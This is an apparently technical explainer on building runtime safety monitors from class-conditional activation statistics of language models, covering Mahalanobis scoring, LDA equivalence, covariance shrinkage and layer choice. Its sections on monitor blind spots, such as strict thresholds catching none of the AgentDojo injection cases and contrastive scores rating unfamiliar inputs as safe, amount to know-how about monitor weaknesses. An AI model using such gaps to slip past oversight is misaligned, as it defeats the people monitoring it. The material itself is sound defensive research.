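# Using class-conditional activation statistics as a runtime safety monitor

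## What the monitor reads and what it has to decide

A runtime safety monitor is a program that runs beside a language model, checks requests or responses for signs of harm, and raises an alarm while there is still time to act. Some monitors read the text, while others read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. One way to build the second kind is to run the model on two labelled sets of examples, such as safe and harmful requests, record the activations, and summarise each set with class-conditional statistics, such as the average and spread for that class. In use, the monitor compares the activations from each new request with these statistics and raises an alarm if the activations fit the harmful class better, or fit no known class. The method has no settled name, and papers present it as latent prototypes, Gaussian discriminant analysis or contrastive Mahalanobis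 detection.

### From a request to an alarm

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a script that tries a list of passwords against a login page. The software first splits the request into, say, 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs an updated one. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so even this short request produces 480 activations, or nearly two million numbers.

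A monitor usually reads only a small part of the model's activations. The harmful-prompt detector for Llama-3.1-8B in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) keeps only the last token's activation from each prompt. The usual reason for this choice, given in *False Sense of Security* (2025), is that the model's attention mechanism lets the last token draw on everything before it, so its activation can carry information about the whole prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the activations of all the tokens at one layer near the middle of the network.

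The monitor then converts the activations it has read into a single score, which should be higher for harmful requests, and compares it with a threshold that the builder set in advance. If the score is below the threshold, the model answers as usual.

Systems respond differently when a score exceeds the threshold. They may block the request or send it to a human reviewer. In Anthropic's design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an alarm from the first stage sends the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute, without refusing it. Kramár and colleagues also test a version with two thresholds, where a second language model decides the cases between them. For Claude Fable 5, according to a launch post quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a weaker model answered the flagged requests and the user received a notice. These choices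 determine how many false alarms are tolerable. In one version of the Anthropic cascade, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, a rate that would be intolerable if the system refused all those requests outright.

The monitor can also decide before the request ends. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compute a harm score at every token and raise an alert at the first token whose score crosses the threshold. In the example they plot, the score starts near zero and rises as the request continues. If the model then refuses, the score should fall again so that the refusal can go through. Their monitor is a small trained network and uses no class statistics, but like a monitor that does, it computes a score from activations and compares it with a threshold.

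### Counting the mistakes

A class label is the tag that puts an example in a class, for instance 0 for safe and 1 for harmful. Given labelled examples that played no part in building the monitor, the builder can count its errors. Take seven requests. Four are benign and score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Three are harmful and score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

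| Threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 0.85 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Each row is a possible operating point, the pair of rates that a monitor has at its deployed threshold.

AUROC, the metric papers report most often, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The seven requests make 12 harmful-benign pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

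This makes AUROC useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to whether one is fit to deploy. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool outputs to hijack an AI agent. The monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen beforehand to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

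The two results are compatible. The AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and harmful cases, so a few safe cases at the top of the ranking barely lower it, but they can push a strict threshold above every harmful case. The setup also made the threshold stricter than the AUROC suggests, because each case combined ten attempts by the agent and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the budget. The sample was small, at 38 cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 in advance and labels the test's support insufficient.

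Recall at a stated false positive rate is more informative. Alfano and colleagues report that their monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. A 5% rate would still produce many false alarms on a service where nearly all users are benign. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

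### Four kinds of monitor

Class statistics are one of four common ways to get a score, and they are easy to confuse with their neighbours.

- A class-statistics monitor summarises the activations of each labelled class and measures how well a new activation fits each summary. *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, fits one Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud of points) to benign activations and another to malicious ones at each chosen layer, then measures the distance to both.
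- A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that training has tuned to separate the labelled examples.
- A one-class anomaly detector starts from normal examples alone and flags whatever lies far from them, as in the detector that Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, fits to ordinary prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) also models only safe text.
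- A text classifier ignores the activations and judges the written words, often by putting the request to a second language model with instructions to classify it.

Trained probes have the best-documented deployment. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed probes now running in Google's Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying "probes" on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse in real time.

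In principle, a text classifier that sees the model's full input could recover any information an activation monitor uses. Gao's argument defines O as everything an outside observer can see, A as the activation, and Y as the fact to predict. If the model computes A from O by a fixed rule, an observer with O and unlimited skill can recompute A, so A adds no information about Y: I(Y; A | O) = 0. The argument fails if the observer lacks part of the model's input, such as a system prompt. It also applies only to an ideal reader, and real text classifiers fall well short of that. The practical case for activations is that the monitored model has already processed the text, so a small monitor can reuse that work with little extra computation.

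### Origins in image classification

The statistical core of the method comes from work on images. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) wanted to detect images that a classifier handles badly, either because they are unlike its training data or because an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it. They recorded the network's activations on its training images, then computed a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix, a table of how the values vary together, shared by all classes. This modeled each class as a Gaussian distribution around its own mean. They scored a new image by its distance from the nearest distribution and treated an image far from all of them as abnormal.

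When a classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 photographs and tested with unfamiliar pictures from another dataset, LSUN, recall was 90.9% at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method.

The clouds alone do not explain the gain. On a different pair of datasets, the plain distance at the final layer had a recall of 54.5% at the same FPR, compared with 86.6% for ODIN. It beat ODIN only when Lee and colleagues slightly changed each image before scoring it (92.3%), combined distances from several layers (91.5%), or did both (96.4%). Combining layers carries over to language models fairly easily, but changing the input slightly has no direct counterpart because a prompt consists of discrete tokens.

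At about the same time, researchers in runtime verification, the field that checks running software against a specification, built per-class monitors without using probability. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each neuron in a layer is on or off. For each class, it stores the patterns from all correctly classified training images. In use, it warns if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than a set number of neurons, a tolerance that serves as a threshold. On the MNIST handwritten digits, raising the tolerance from zero to two reduced warnings from 7.66% of validation images to 0.6%. It also reduced the share of misclassified digits that drew a warning from about 69% to about 16%, as calculated from the paper's figures.

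Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, stored ranges instead of on-off patterns. If a neuron's values ran from 0 to 0.04 on the training images of a class, a value of 0.3 is outside the range, and the monitor rejects the network's decision. The ranges for all the neurons together form a box, and a class can have several boxes. The monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, treat this as a key difference between the two communities, because verification researchers draw a boundary that encloses all the data seen so far, while a statistical cut-off generally does not.

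All of these monitors compared a new input with familiar, correctly handled examples. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) added separate boxes for inputs that the network had misclassified, which comes closer to comparing a safe class with a harmful one.

*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of the Gaussian approach on language models, though it studied linguistic anomalies rather than safety. It fitted one Gaussian per layer to activations from ordinary English sentences and tested whether unacceptable sentences landed further from the centre. About 1,000 sentences were enough for the fit. With the best of three models, the unacceptable sentence scored as more anomalous in 83% of pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Grammatical but implausible sentences, such as one in which a customer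 serves a waitress, did not stand out at any intermediate layer, while words that were merely rare stood out in the lower layers.

### Where the labels come from

Lee and colleagues had reason to expect the activations to form one tidy cloud per class, because their network was trained to tell exactly those classes apart. They also showed that a classifier built from Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance has the same mathematical form as softmax, the final step that turns a network's outputs into class probabilities. But they concluded only that the activations "might" form such clouds, and then tested this by experiment.

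That reasoning does not apply to a language model. The output classes of its softmax are the possible next tokens, whereas "harmful" and "deceptive" are labels that the monitor's builder adds. Safety training may well give a model some internal distinction between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but nothing guarantees that this distinction matches the builder's definition, or that the activations for all harmful requests form a single cluster. Whether they do has to be tested on each model.

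The definition involves a good deal of choice. In its account of the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The password script from the start of this section would probably count as high-risk dual use, since that category includes brute-force attacks on credentials. Security professionals run such attacks on their clients' systems. The legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is asking and with what authorisation, and if the prompt contains no evidence of either, no monitor can find it in the text or in the activations. Anthropic chose to block all high-risk dual use requests for the time being. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

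The line between allowed and disallowed requests can also move. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 states that the newer model's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If the policy changes in this way but the model stays the same, the activations for such a request don't change. Its label does, so the builder of a class-statistics monitor has to recompute the statistics from relabelled examples.

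Labelling methods also affect the reported results. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into passages and answer a fixed set of policy questions about each one. A passage received a label only if every line of questioning that remained open led to the same verdict. This keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but the 93.1% recall was measured on passages where the language model reached a clear verdict. Borderline requests are the hardest for a cybersecurity monitor to classify.

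"Deceptive" is a harder label to assign than "harmful". People can often decide whether a request is harmful by reading it. Calling an answer deceptive means claiming that the model represented one thing as true and stated another. A false answer reads the same whether the model was deceiving or wrong.

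## How class means and covariances become an alarm score

The formulas that turn class statistics into a score do not depend on what the labels mean. The classes below are safe (0) and harmful (1), with one activation per example, but the same formulas would apply to other classes, such as honest and deceptive.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the labelled examples and record an activation x, a vector of d numbers, for each one.
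2. Average the activations in each class to get the class means, m₀ and m₁.
3. Compute a covariance matrix for each class, S₀ and S₁. This is a table with d rows and d columns. For the entry in row i and column j, take each example's deviation from its class mean in dimension i, multiply it by the deviation in dimension j, and average the products. The diagonal entries are the variances. Many monitors merge the two tables into one shared, or pooled, covariance S, weighting each class by its number of examples.
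4. Regularise the covariance, which means adjusting it so that it has a stable inverse.
5. Invert it.
6. For each new activation, compute a score from the means and the inverse, and compare it with the threshold.

The builder does the first five steps once, in advance. Only the last runs beside the model.

The score rests on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from a class mean in units of that class's own spread. Its square is

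D_c²(x) = (x − m_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (x − m_c)

where c is the class and ᵀ turns the column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite this as a sum over the natural axes of the cloud of points, from the longest to the shortest. Along each axis, the formula squares the offset from the mean and divides it by the variance. An offset of 2 adds 1 to the total if the variance along that axis is 4, and 16 if the variance is 0.25. The same step away from the mean is therefore stronger evidence in a direction where the class rarely varies.

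If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the distances give the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable x is under the two classes:

log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] = ½ [D₀²(x) − D₁²(x)] + ½ log (|S₀| / |S₁|)

A positive value favours the harmful class. The last term contains the determinants |S₀| and |S₁|, which measure the volume each class fills. A class spread over a larger volume has a lower density at its centre, and the term accounts for that. Adding the prior term log (π₁ / π₀) gives the log odds that x is harmful, where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of harmful and safe cases in actual use.

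Simplified scores keep only the difference in distances and drop the other two terms. With one Gaussian per class, those terms are the same for every input, so dropping them does not change the ranking or the AUROC, and a threshold chosen on validation data compensates for their absence. They matter if the builder sets the threshold at zero or reads the score as a probability. If one request in a thousand is harmful, for example, the prior term is −6.9, which can outweigh quite strong evidence from the activation.

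### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Safe activations average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (2, 0). In both classes, each number has variance 1 and the two numbers have covariance 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together.

A new activation at (1.5, 1.5) is closer to the harmful mean in Euclidean distance, at 1.58 against 2.12 for the safe mean. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 10.28 from the harmful mean and 2.5 from the safe mean. The log ratio is half the difference, (2.5 − 10.28)/2 = −3.89, so a monitor with its threshold at zero classifies the input as safe.

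The second number has the same average in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own, but it helps predict the first number. Among activations whose second number is 1.5, the first number averages 1.2 in the safe class and 3.2 in the harmful class. The observed first number is 1.5, which is much closer to the safe average.

The correction also improves average performance. A monitor that used only the line between the two means would have an AUROC of 0.92 on these classes, compared with 0.99 for the full log ratio.

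A similar gain appears in real activations. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, tried both distances in a monitor for harmful prompts. They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). With activations from the last layer alone, switching from plain to Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 6 to 10 points on each of four models, for example from 77.2 to 86.3 on Llama-8B.

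### With a shared covariance, the monitor is a linear probe

Expanding the squared distance to class c gives three terms:

D_c²(x) = xᵀS⁻¹x − 2m_cᵀS⁻¹x + m_cᵀS⁻¹m_c

Only the first is quadratic in x. If both classes use the same S, this term is identical for both and cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other. The determinants cancel too. What remains is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant:

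log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] = wᵀx + b

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

b = −½ (m₁ᵀS⁻¹m₁ − m₀ᵀS⁻¹m₀)

In the worked example the score is 5.56x₁ − 4.44x₂ − 5.56, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the activation. At (1.5, 1.5) this gives −3.89, as before.

A class-statistics monitor with a shared covariance is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from a formula instead of from training. The formula is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which appears in language-model research under several names. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls its version mass-mean probing and notes that the covariance-corrected form coincides with LDA. If the covariance is also spherical, meaning the variance is equal in every direction, the weight vector points from one mean to the other, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

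The equivalence is visible in what a finished monitor stores. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe their method using distances to class "prototypes", but after fitting they keep only the products S⁻¹m_c and the constants. They put this at about 24 KB per layer for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, whereas the full covariance matrix would take about 34 MB at the same precision. Their complete monitor is not quite linear, because it converts each layer's score into a probability before combining the layers. The probability formula printed in their paper lacks a minus sign and a square. As written, it would give the more distant class the higher probability, so it is presumably a misprint.

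Papers that compare class statistics with a linear probe are often comparing two ways of choosing weights for the same kind of function. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, adjusts the weights until they predict the labels well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, both methods give the same direction with unlimited data. They can give different directions when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

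Results are mixed on whether the formula outperforms logistic regression. In the last-layer comparison by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the formula beat logistic regression by 1.0 to 2.6 points of F1 on three models and matched it on the fourth. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which studies the detection of false answers, logistic regression did better, with an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.920 for LDA with a regularised covariance and 0.834 for the plain difference between the means.

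The weights do not reliably show where the classes differ. In the worked example, the second number has the same average in both classes but gets a large negative weight because it cancels noise in the first. A good detector can also rely on patterns that have little influence on what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker pushed activations along different directions to change a model's behaviour. For truthfulness, pushing along a direction close to the best detector moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as pushing along the plain mean difference, with the side effects on unrelated text held equal.

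### Separate covariances let spread count as evidence

If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. The boundary between the classes becomes curved (in two dimensions, it can be an ellipse or a hyperbola, for example), so the monitor can separate classes that no linear probe can.

Suppose a single number x averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for safe cases and 3 for harmful ones. Because the means are equal, a linear score has a weight of zero on x and an AUROC of 0.5. The log ratio with separate variances is 0.44x² − 1.10, which is negative when x is near zero and positive when x is above about 1.6 or below about −1.6. Its AUROC is about 0.80.

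The −1.10 is the determinant term. Without it, the score would never be negative, so a monitor with its threshold at zero would never favour the safe class.

The determinant term grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose harmful and safe activations have equal means, but harmful activations have a 10% larger standard deviation in each of 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions. The distance terms alone give a typical safe activation a score of about +355, which would look like overwhelming evidence of harm. The determinant term adds about −390, bringing the score to −35. A monitor that omits this term therefore needs a threshold set from data.

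Separate covariances also require more data, because there are twice as many entries to estimate and each class's covariance must be estimated from that class's examples alone. Harmful examples are usually scarcer, and errors in their covariance no longer cancel between the two distances.

### Closer to one class, or close to neither

A second input to the worked example, at (−3, 3), has a log ratio of −35.6. With equal priors, this implies a probability of harm below one in a quadrillion. But the input is unlike anything in either class, since it lies 9.5 units from the safe mean and even further from the harmful one.

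The table compares four inputs. The last column is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class mean.

| Input | D² to safe | D² to harmful | Log ratio | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 10.28 | −3.89 | 1.58 |
| (2, 0) | 11.11 | 0 | +5.56 | 0 |
| (−3, 3) | 90 | 161.11 | −35.56 | 9.49 |
| (5, −3) | 161.11 | 90 | +35.56 | 9.49 |

The log ratio is a contrastive score, meaning it measures how much better one class fits than the other, even when both fit badly. So (5, −3) gets a far higher harm score than the harmful mean itself, although it is just as strange as (−3, 3). Lee and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer distances for detecting abnormal images, since a classifier can assign a very high probability to a class even when the image is far from all its training data.

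By contrast, a monitor that uses the distance to the nearest class would flag both strange inputs and pass the harmful mean, whose distance to the harmful class is zero. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to detect new kinds of prompts. Its guard is GPT-2, a small language model, trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The method computes two class means and a shared covariance from the guard's activations, and treats a prompt as new if it is too far from both means. The guard uses an ordinary classifier to choose which prompts to block, and the distance to choose which prompts to update itself on, since a distant prompt may be a new type of attack.

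The main argument for contrastive scores is that unfamiliar prompts are often harmless. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) took an existing detector that modelled only benign inputs, added a matching model of malicious inputs, and scored each input by the difference between the two. On a test with varied benign sources, AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915.

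Their own Gaussian score subtracts the distances without squaring them. If the two classes share a covariance, this leaves the zero boundary in the same place but compresses extreme scores. The difference is −3.2 for (−3, 3) and −1.6 for (1.5, 1.5), so the strange input still looks safe, but only twice as safe instead of nine times. A monitor needs two scores, each with its own threshold, to raise an alarm both for known harm and for inputs unlike anything in its data.

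### Estimating a covariance from too few examples

In the worked example, the covariance was known exactly. In practice the builder has to estimate it, and the method most often goes wrong at this step. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 distinct entries, or about 8.4 million.

With 1,000 labelled examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most 998 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,098 or so directions is exactly zero. The estimated covariance matrix is therefore singular (it has no inverse), because inverting it would require dividing by those zeros.

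The estimate can also be poor when there are more examples than dimensions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the builder has 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The inverse covariance gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most.

The simplest way to improve the covariance estimate is to pool the classes, so that every example contributes to one matrix. The builder must first subtract each class's mean from its examples, or the difference between the classes will count as spread within them. Even with pooling, 1,000 examples are too few for 4,096 dimensions, so most monitors also shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

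Ridge regularisation adds a positive constant λ to every variance, replacing S with S + λI, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). No direction then has a variance below λ, so the inverse exists. A very small λ leaves the estimated covariance almost unchanged, while a very large one makes it negligible, leaving the plain difference between the means.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ between these extremes on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews. Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain mean difference. Neither concept is harmfulness, so the best setting may differ for a safety monitor. The scale of λ needs care on any task, because the average variance was about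 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A value copied from one model to the other would either have almost no effect or overwhelm the covariance.

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which Hua and colleagues use, mixes the estimate with a spherical matrix that has the same average variance:

S_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α (tr(S) / d) I

Here tr(S) is the sum of the variances, and α runs from 0 (no shrinkage) to 1 (fully spherical). A formula sets α from the data, so the builder does not have to tune it. Apart from an overall scale factor, shrinkage gives the same matrix as ridge, with α = ½ corresponding to λ equal to the average variance. The formula is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, but a different α may detect harm better, which a builder with spare labelled examples can check.

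Another option is to shrink the covariance estimate towards its own diagonal, which keeps the separate variances and weakens only the correlations. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) does this because it has too few samples to estimate an invertible covariance. Full shrinkage leaves only the 4,096 diagonal entries. This is stable and takes little compute, but it would change the result in the worked example. Both variances there are 1, so dropping the correlation makes the score depend on plain distance again, and the monitor classifies (1.5, 1.5) as harmful with a log ratio of +1.

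Regularised covariance estimates can work with little data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a ridge-type estimate and report an average F1 on Llama-8B of 82.7 with 100 training prompts, 86.2 with 1,000 and 88.1 with the full training set. The estimate from 100 prompts is extremely crude, but the monitor needs only one good direction from it, so its 8.4 million entries don't all have to be accurate.

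Shrinkage matters much less when data is plentiful. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) had 280 to 600 training examples per dimension, and shrinkage left the performance of LDA almost unchanged.

Projection reduces the number of dimensions before computing the covariance. Hua and colleagues train a small neural network to compress about 4,000 numbers to 256, which cuts the covariance to 32,896 entries. But the network itself has around a million parameters to fit from only about 2,000 training samples. Hua and colleagues report that results vary noticeably between training runs and suspect this mismatch is the cause.

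Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler projection that keeps the directions in which the data varies most, but it can discard the directions that best separate the classes. In the worked example, each class has a variance of 1.8 along the rising diagonal and 0.2 across it. Keeping only the direction along the diagonal gives an AUROC of 0.77, while keeping only the direction across it gives 0.99. Bhandari and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they kept the 64 highest-variance directions out of 2,304 as input to a small neural network that detects wrong answers. The network retained 85% of its above-chance AUROC on the kind of questions it was trained on, but only 56% on questions about obscure entities.

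### Several clusters and heavy tails

A single mean describes a class badly if the class consists of separate groups. Suppose safe activations lie around 0 on some axis, while harmful ones form two equal groups around −4 and 4. The harmful mean is also 0, so a score with a shared covariance can't distinguish the classes along this axis. Separate covariances help, because the harmful class is much more spread out, but the fitted harmful Gaussian still peaks at 0, where no harmful cases lie.

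Bhandari and colleagues deliberately give their labels this structure. They add the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer to a quiz question and label the result by whether the word correctly describes the answer. One class therefore contains correct answers marked "True" and wrong answers marked "False", and the other contains the two mismatches. If the activation encoded correctness on one axis and the added word on another, the two class means would be identical.

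LDA still reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 on three models, so the activations must carry some direct trace of the match. A small neural network reached 0.69 to 0.76. With so many examples per dimension, a poor covariance estimate probably doesn't explain the gap, and a linear score is a poor fit for these labels. This doesn't show that harmful requests also need a non-linear monitor, since few builders would choose labels with this pattern.

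A mixture model gives each class several Gaussians and adds up their weighted densities. Hua and colleagues use a simplified version with one Gaussian for each source dataset, so that medical images and casual chat, for instance, have separate means. Their score is the distance to the nearest benign Gaussian minus the distance to the nearest malicious one.

Dropping the determinants can change the ranking here because each Gaussian has its own covariance, so the missing term differs between them. The score can then assign an input to a diffuse dataset when the full likelihood would assign it to a compact one. Each Gaussian also has fewer examples, which again makes its covariance hard to estimate. This is one reason for the projection to 256 dimensions.

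A Gaussian produces a value more than six standard deviations from the mean about twice in a billion draws. If real activations have heavier tails and produce one in every ten thousand prompts, a distance threshold taken from Gaussian theory will cause far more false alarms than planned. Extreme examples in the fitting data also inflate the covariance, which makes other unusual inputs look closer to the mean than they should.

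Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out benign examples corrects the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution, but it can't fix errors in how the scores rank examples. A mixture model that includes a broad Gaussian for outliers can help with the ranking.

Nearest-neighbour scores don't use means or covariances. The version in Hua and colleagues' paper stores the projected training activations, scaled to unit length. For a new input, it finds the distance to the 50th nearest benign example and subtracts the distance to the 50th nearest malicious one. The score can follow clusters of any shape, and using the 50th neighbour stops a few odd examples from deciding the result. But the monitor has to store and search its training data, and the score depends on how many examples each class has, because neighbours are closer together in a larger class.

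In Hua and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, the two approaches performed similarly, with an average AUROC at the best layer of 0.986 for the Gaussian score and 0.977 for nearest neighbours. The Gaussian assumption did not visibly hurt performance, but the conditions favoured it because the researchers had trained their projection to gather each dataset into a tight cluster.

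### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In high dimensions, the distance to the nearest class can also miss a large deviation along a single direction. For an ordinary member of a Gaussian class, the squared distance is about d, the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, it is typically 4,096, give or take 90. A deviation of five standard deviations along one meaningful direction adds only 25, which is well within that variation.

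Ren and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers. They took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on similar but unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance. They looked like familiar ones along the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total distance.

Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

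R_c(x) = D_c²(x) − D_all²(x)

D_all² uses the mean and covariance of all training examples, ignoring their labels. The anomaly score is the smallest R_c over the classes. Apart from constants, this is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the background. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute almost equally to both distances, so their contributions nearly cancel. On the CIFAR test, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

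Relative distance helped most on models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Ren and colleagues used the language model BERT to detect requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle. Without fine-tuning, relative distance raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the assistant's known request types, plain distance reached 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. Across six tests on fine-tuned models, each method scored higher on three, and the only large difference was on a genomics task, in favor of relative distance. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says in its review of earlier work that relative distance weakens in high dimensions because correlations are hard to estimate, but it does not test this.

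A safety monitor usually reads a model that nobody trained to separate its labels, so the results without fine-tuning might seem encouraging. But there is a catch when the only classes are safe and harmful. With a shared covariance S, the covariance of all the examples is

S_all = S + π₀π₁ (m₁ − m₀)(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ

where π₀ and π₁ are now the class shares in the training data. The added term comes entirely from the difference between the two means. When the distances are subtracted, everything cancels except the part that depends on the linear score wᵀx. Relative distance then contains no information that a linear probe lacks.

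In the worked example, the input (8, 10) is 10 units from the nearest class, further out than (−3, 3). Its linear score is −5.56, the same as the safe mean's, so its relative distance is also the same and the monitor scores it as ordinary. The tests by Ren and colleagues were less affected by this problem because their data had more classes (100 in CIFAR-100), which differed in more directions. A builder who wants relative distance to detect unfamiliar requests would need to divide the benign data into many categories, or fit the background to a separate, broader collection of text.

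## Which activations to measure: hidden states, projections and sparse features

The formulas in the previous section take one vector per example, but a model computes hundreds or thousands of vectors even for a short request. The builder must therefore choose a layer and one or more tokens, then decide whether to use the raw activations or convert them to another form first. These choices can affect the results as much as the formula does.

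### Choosing a layer

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so activations from neighbouring layers are similar, but what they represent changes with depth. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use activations from middle-to-late layers. They expect safety-related information to have formed by these layers, before the activations become specialised for predicting the next word.

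Class statistics can help choose a layer for a given model with little compute. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) computes the LDA direction at every layer from 500 labelled prompts, measures its AUROC on 100 other prompts, half of them unsafe, and keeps the layer with the highest value. With 50 prompts per class, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test can rule out bad layers but can't reliably rank the good ones. The exact choice may not matter much. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after one cross-validation experiment, and a later run ranked layer 30 first.

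Some detectors are much more sensitive to the choice of layer. When Chen and colleagues tested their anomaly detector on jailbreak attacks against LLaMA3-8B, its AUROC was 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. On Gemma-4-26B, it reached 0.963 at layer 12 but only 0.828 at layer 25, the layer they use in their main results. Adjacent layers share most of their content, so a jump from 0.799 to 0.956 is suspicious. They used the settings selected for layer 25 at every other layer, which may explain part of the gap. A fair comparison would require tuning the settings separately for each layer.

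Combining layers, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues do, avoids relying on a single layer but requires fitting and storing more statistics. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) uses learned weights to combine the tokens within each layer and then the layers themselves, which adds parameters to train.

### Choosing the tokens

A monitor that reads the activation at the last prompt token can act before the model writes anything, but it can't show what the model will do with the request. Chen and colleagues instead read the activation at the final token of the response, which can reflect the whole exchange. This monitor can raise an alarm only after the model has finished writing, so the system must withhold the reply until then or risk the user reading it first.

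For some behaviours, the labels determine which tokens to read. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) created deceptive examples by telling the model in its system prompt to be deceptive. They excluded the system prompt tokens because a detector could otherwise read the label from the instruction. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, they read only the reply. They also removed chat-formatting tokens from a third dataset, where these tokens were identical in both classes, made up 53% of the total and diluted the average. The best way to combine the remaining tokens depended on the behaviour and the data.

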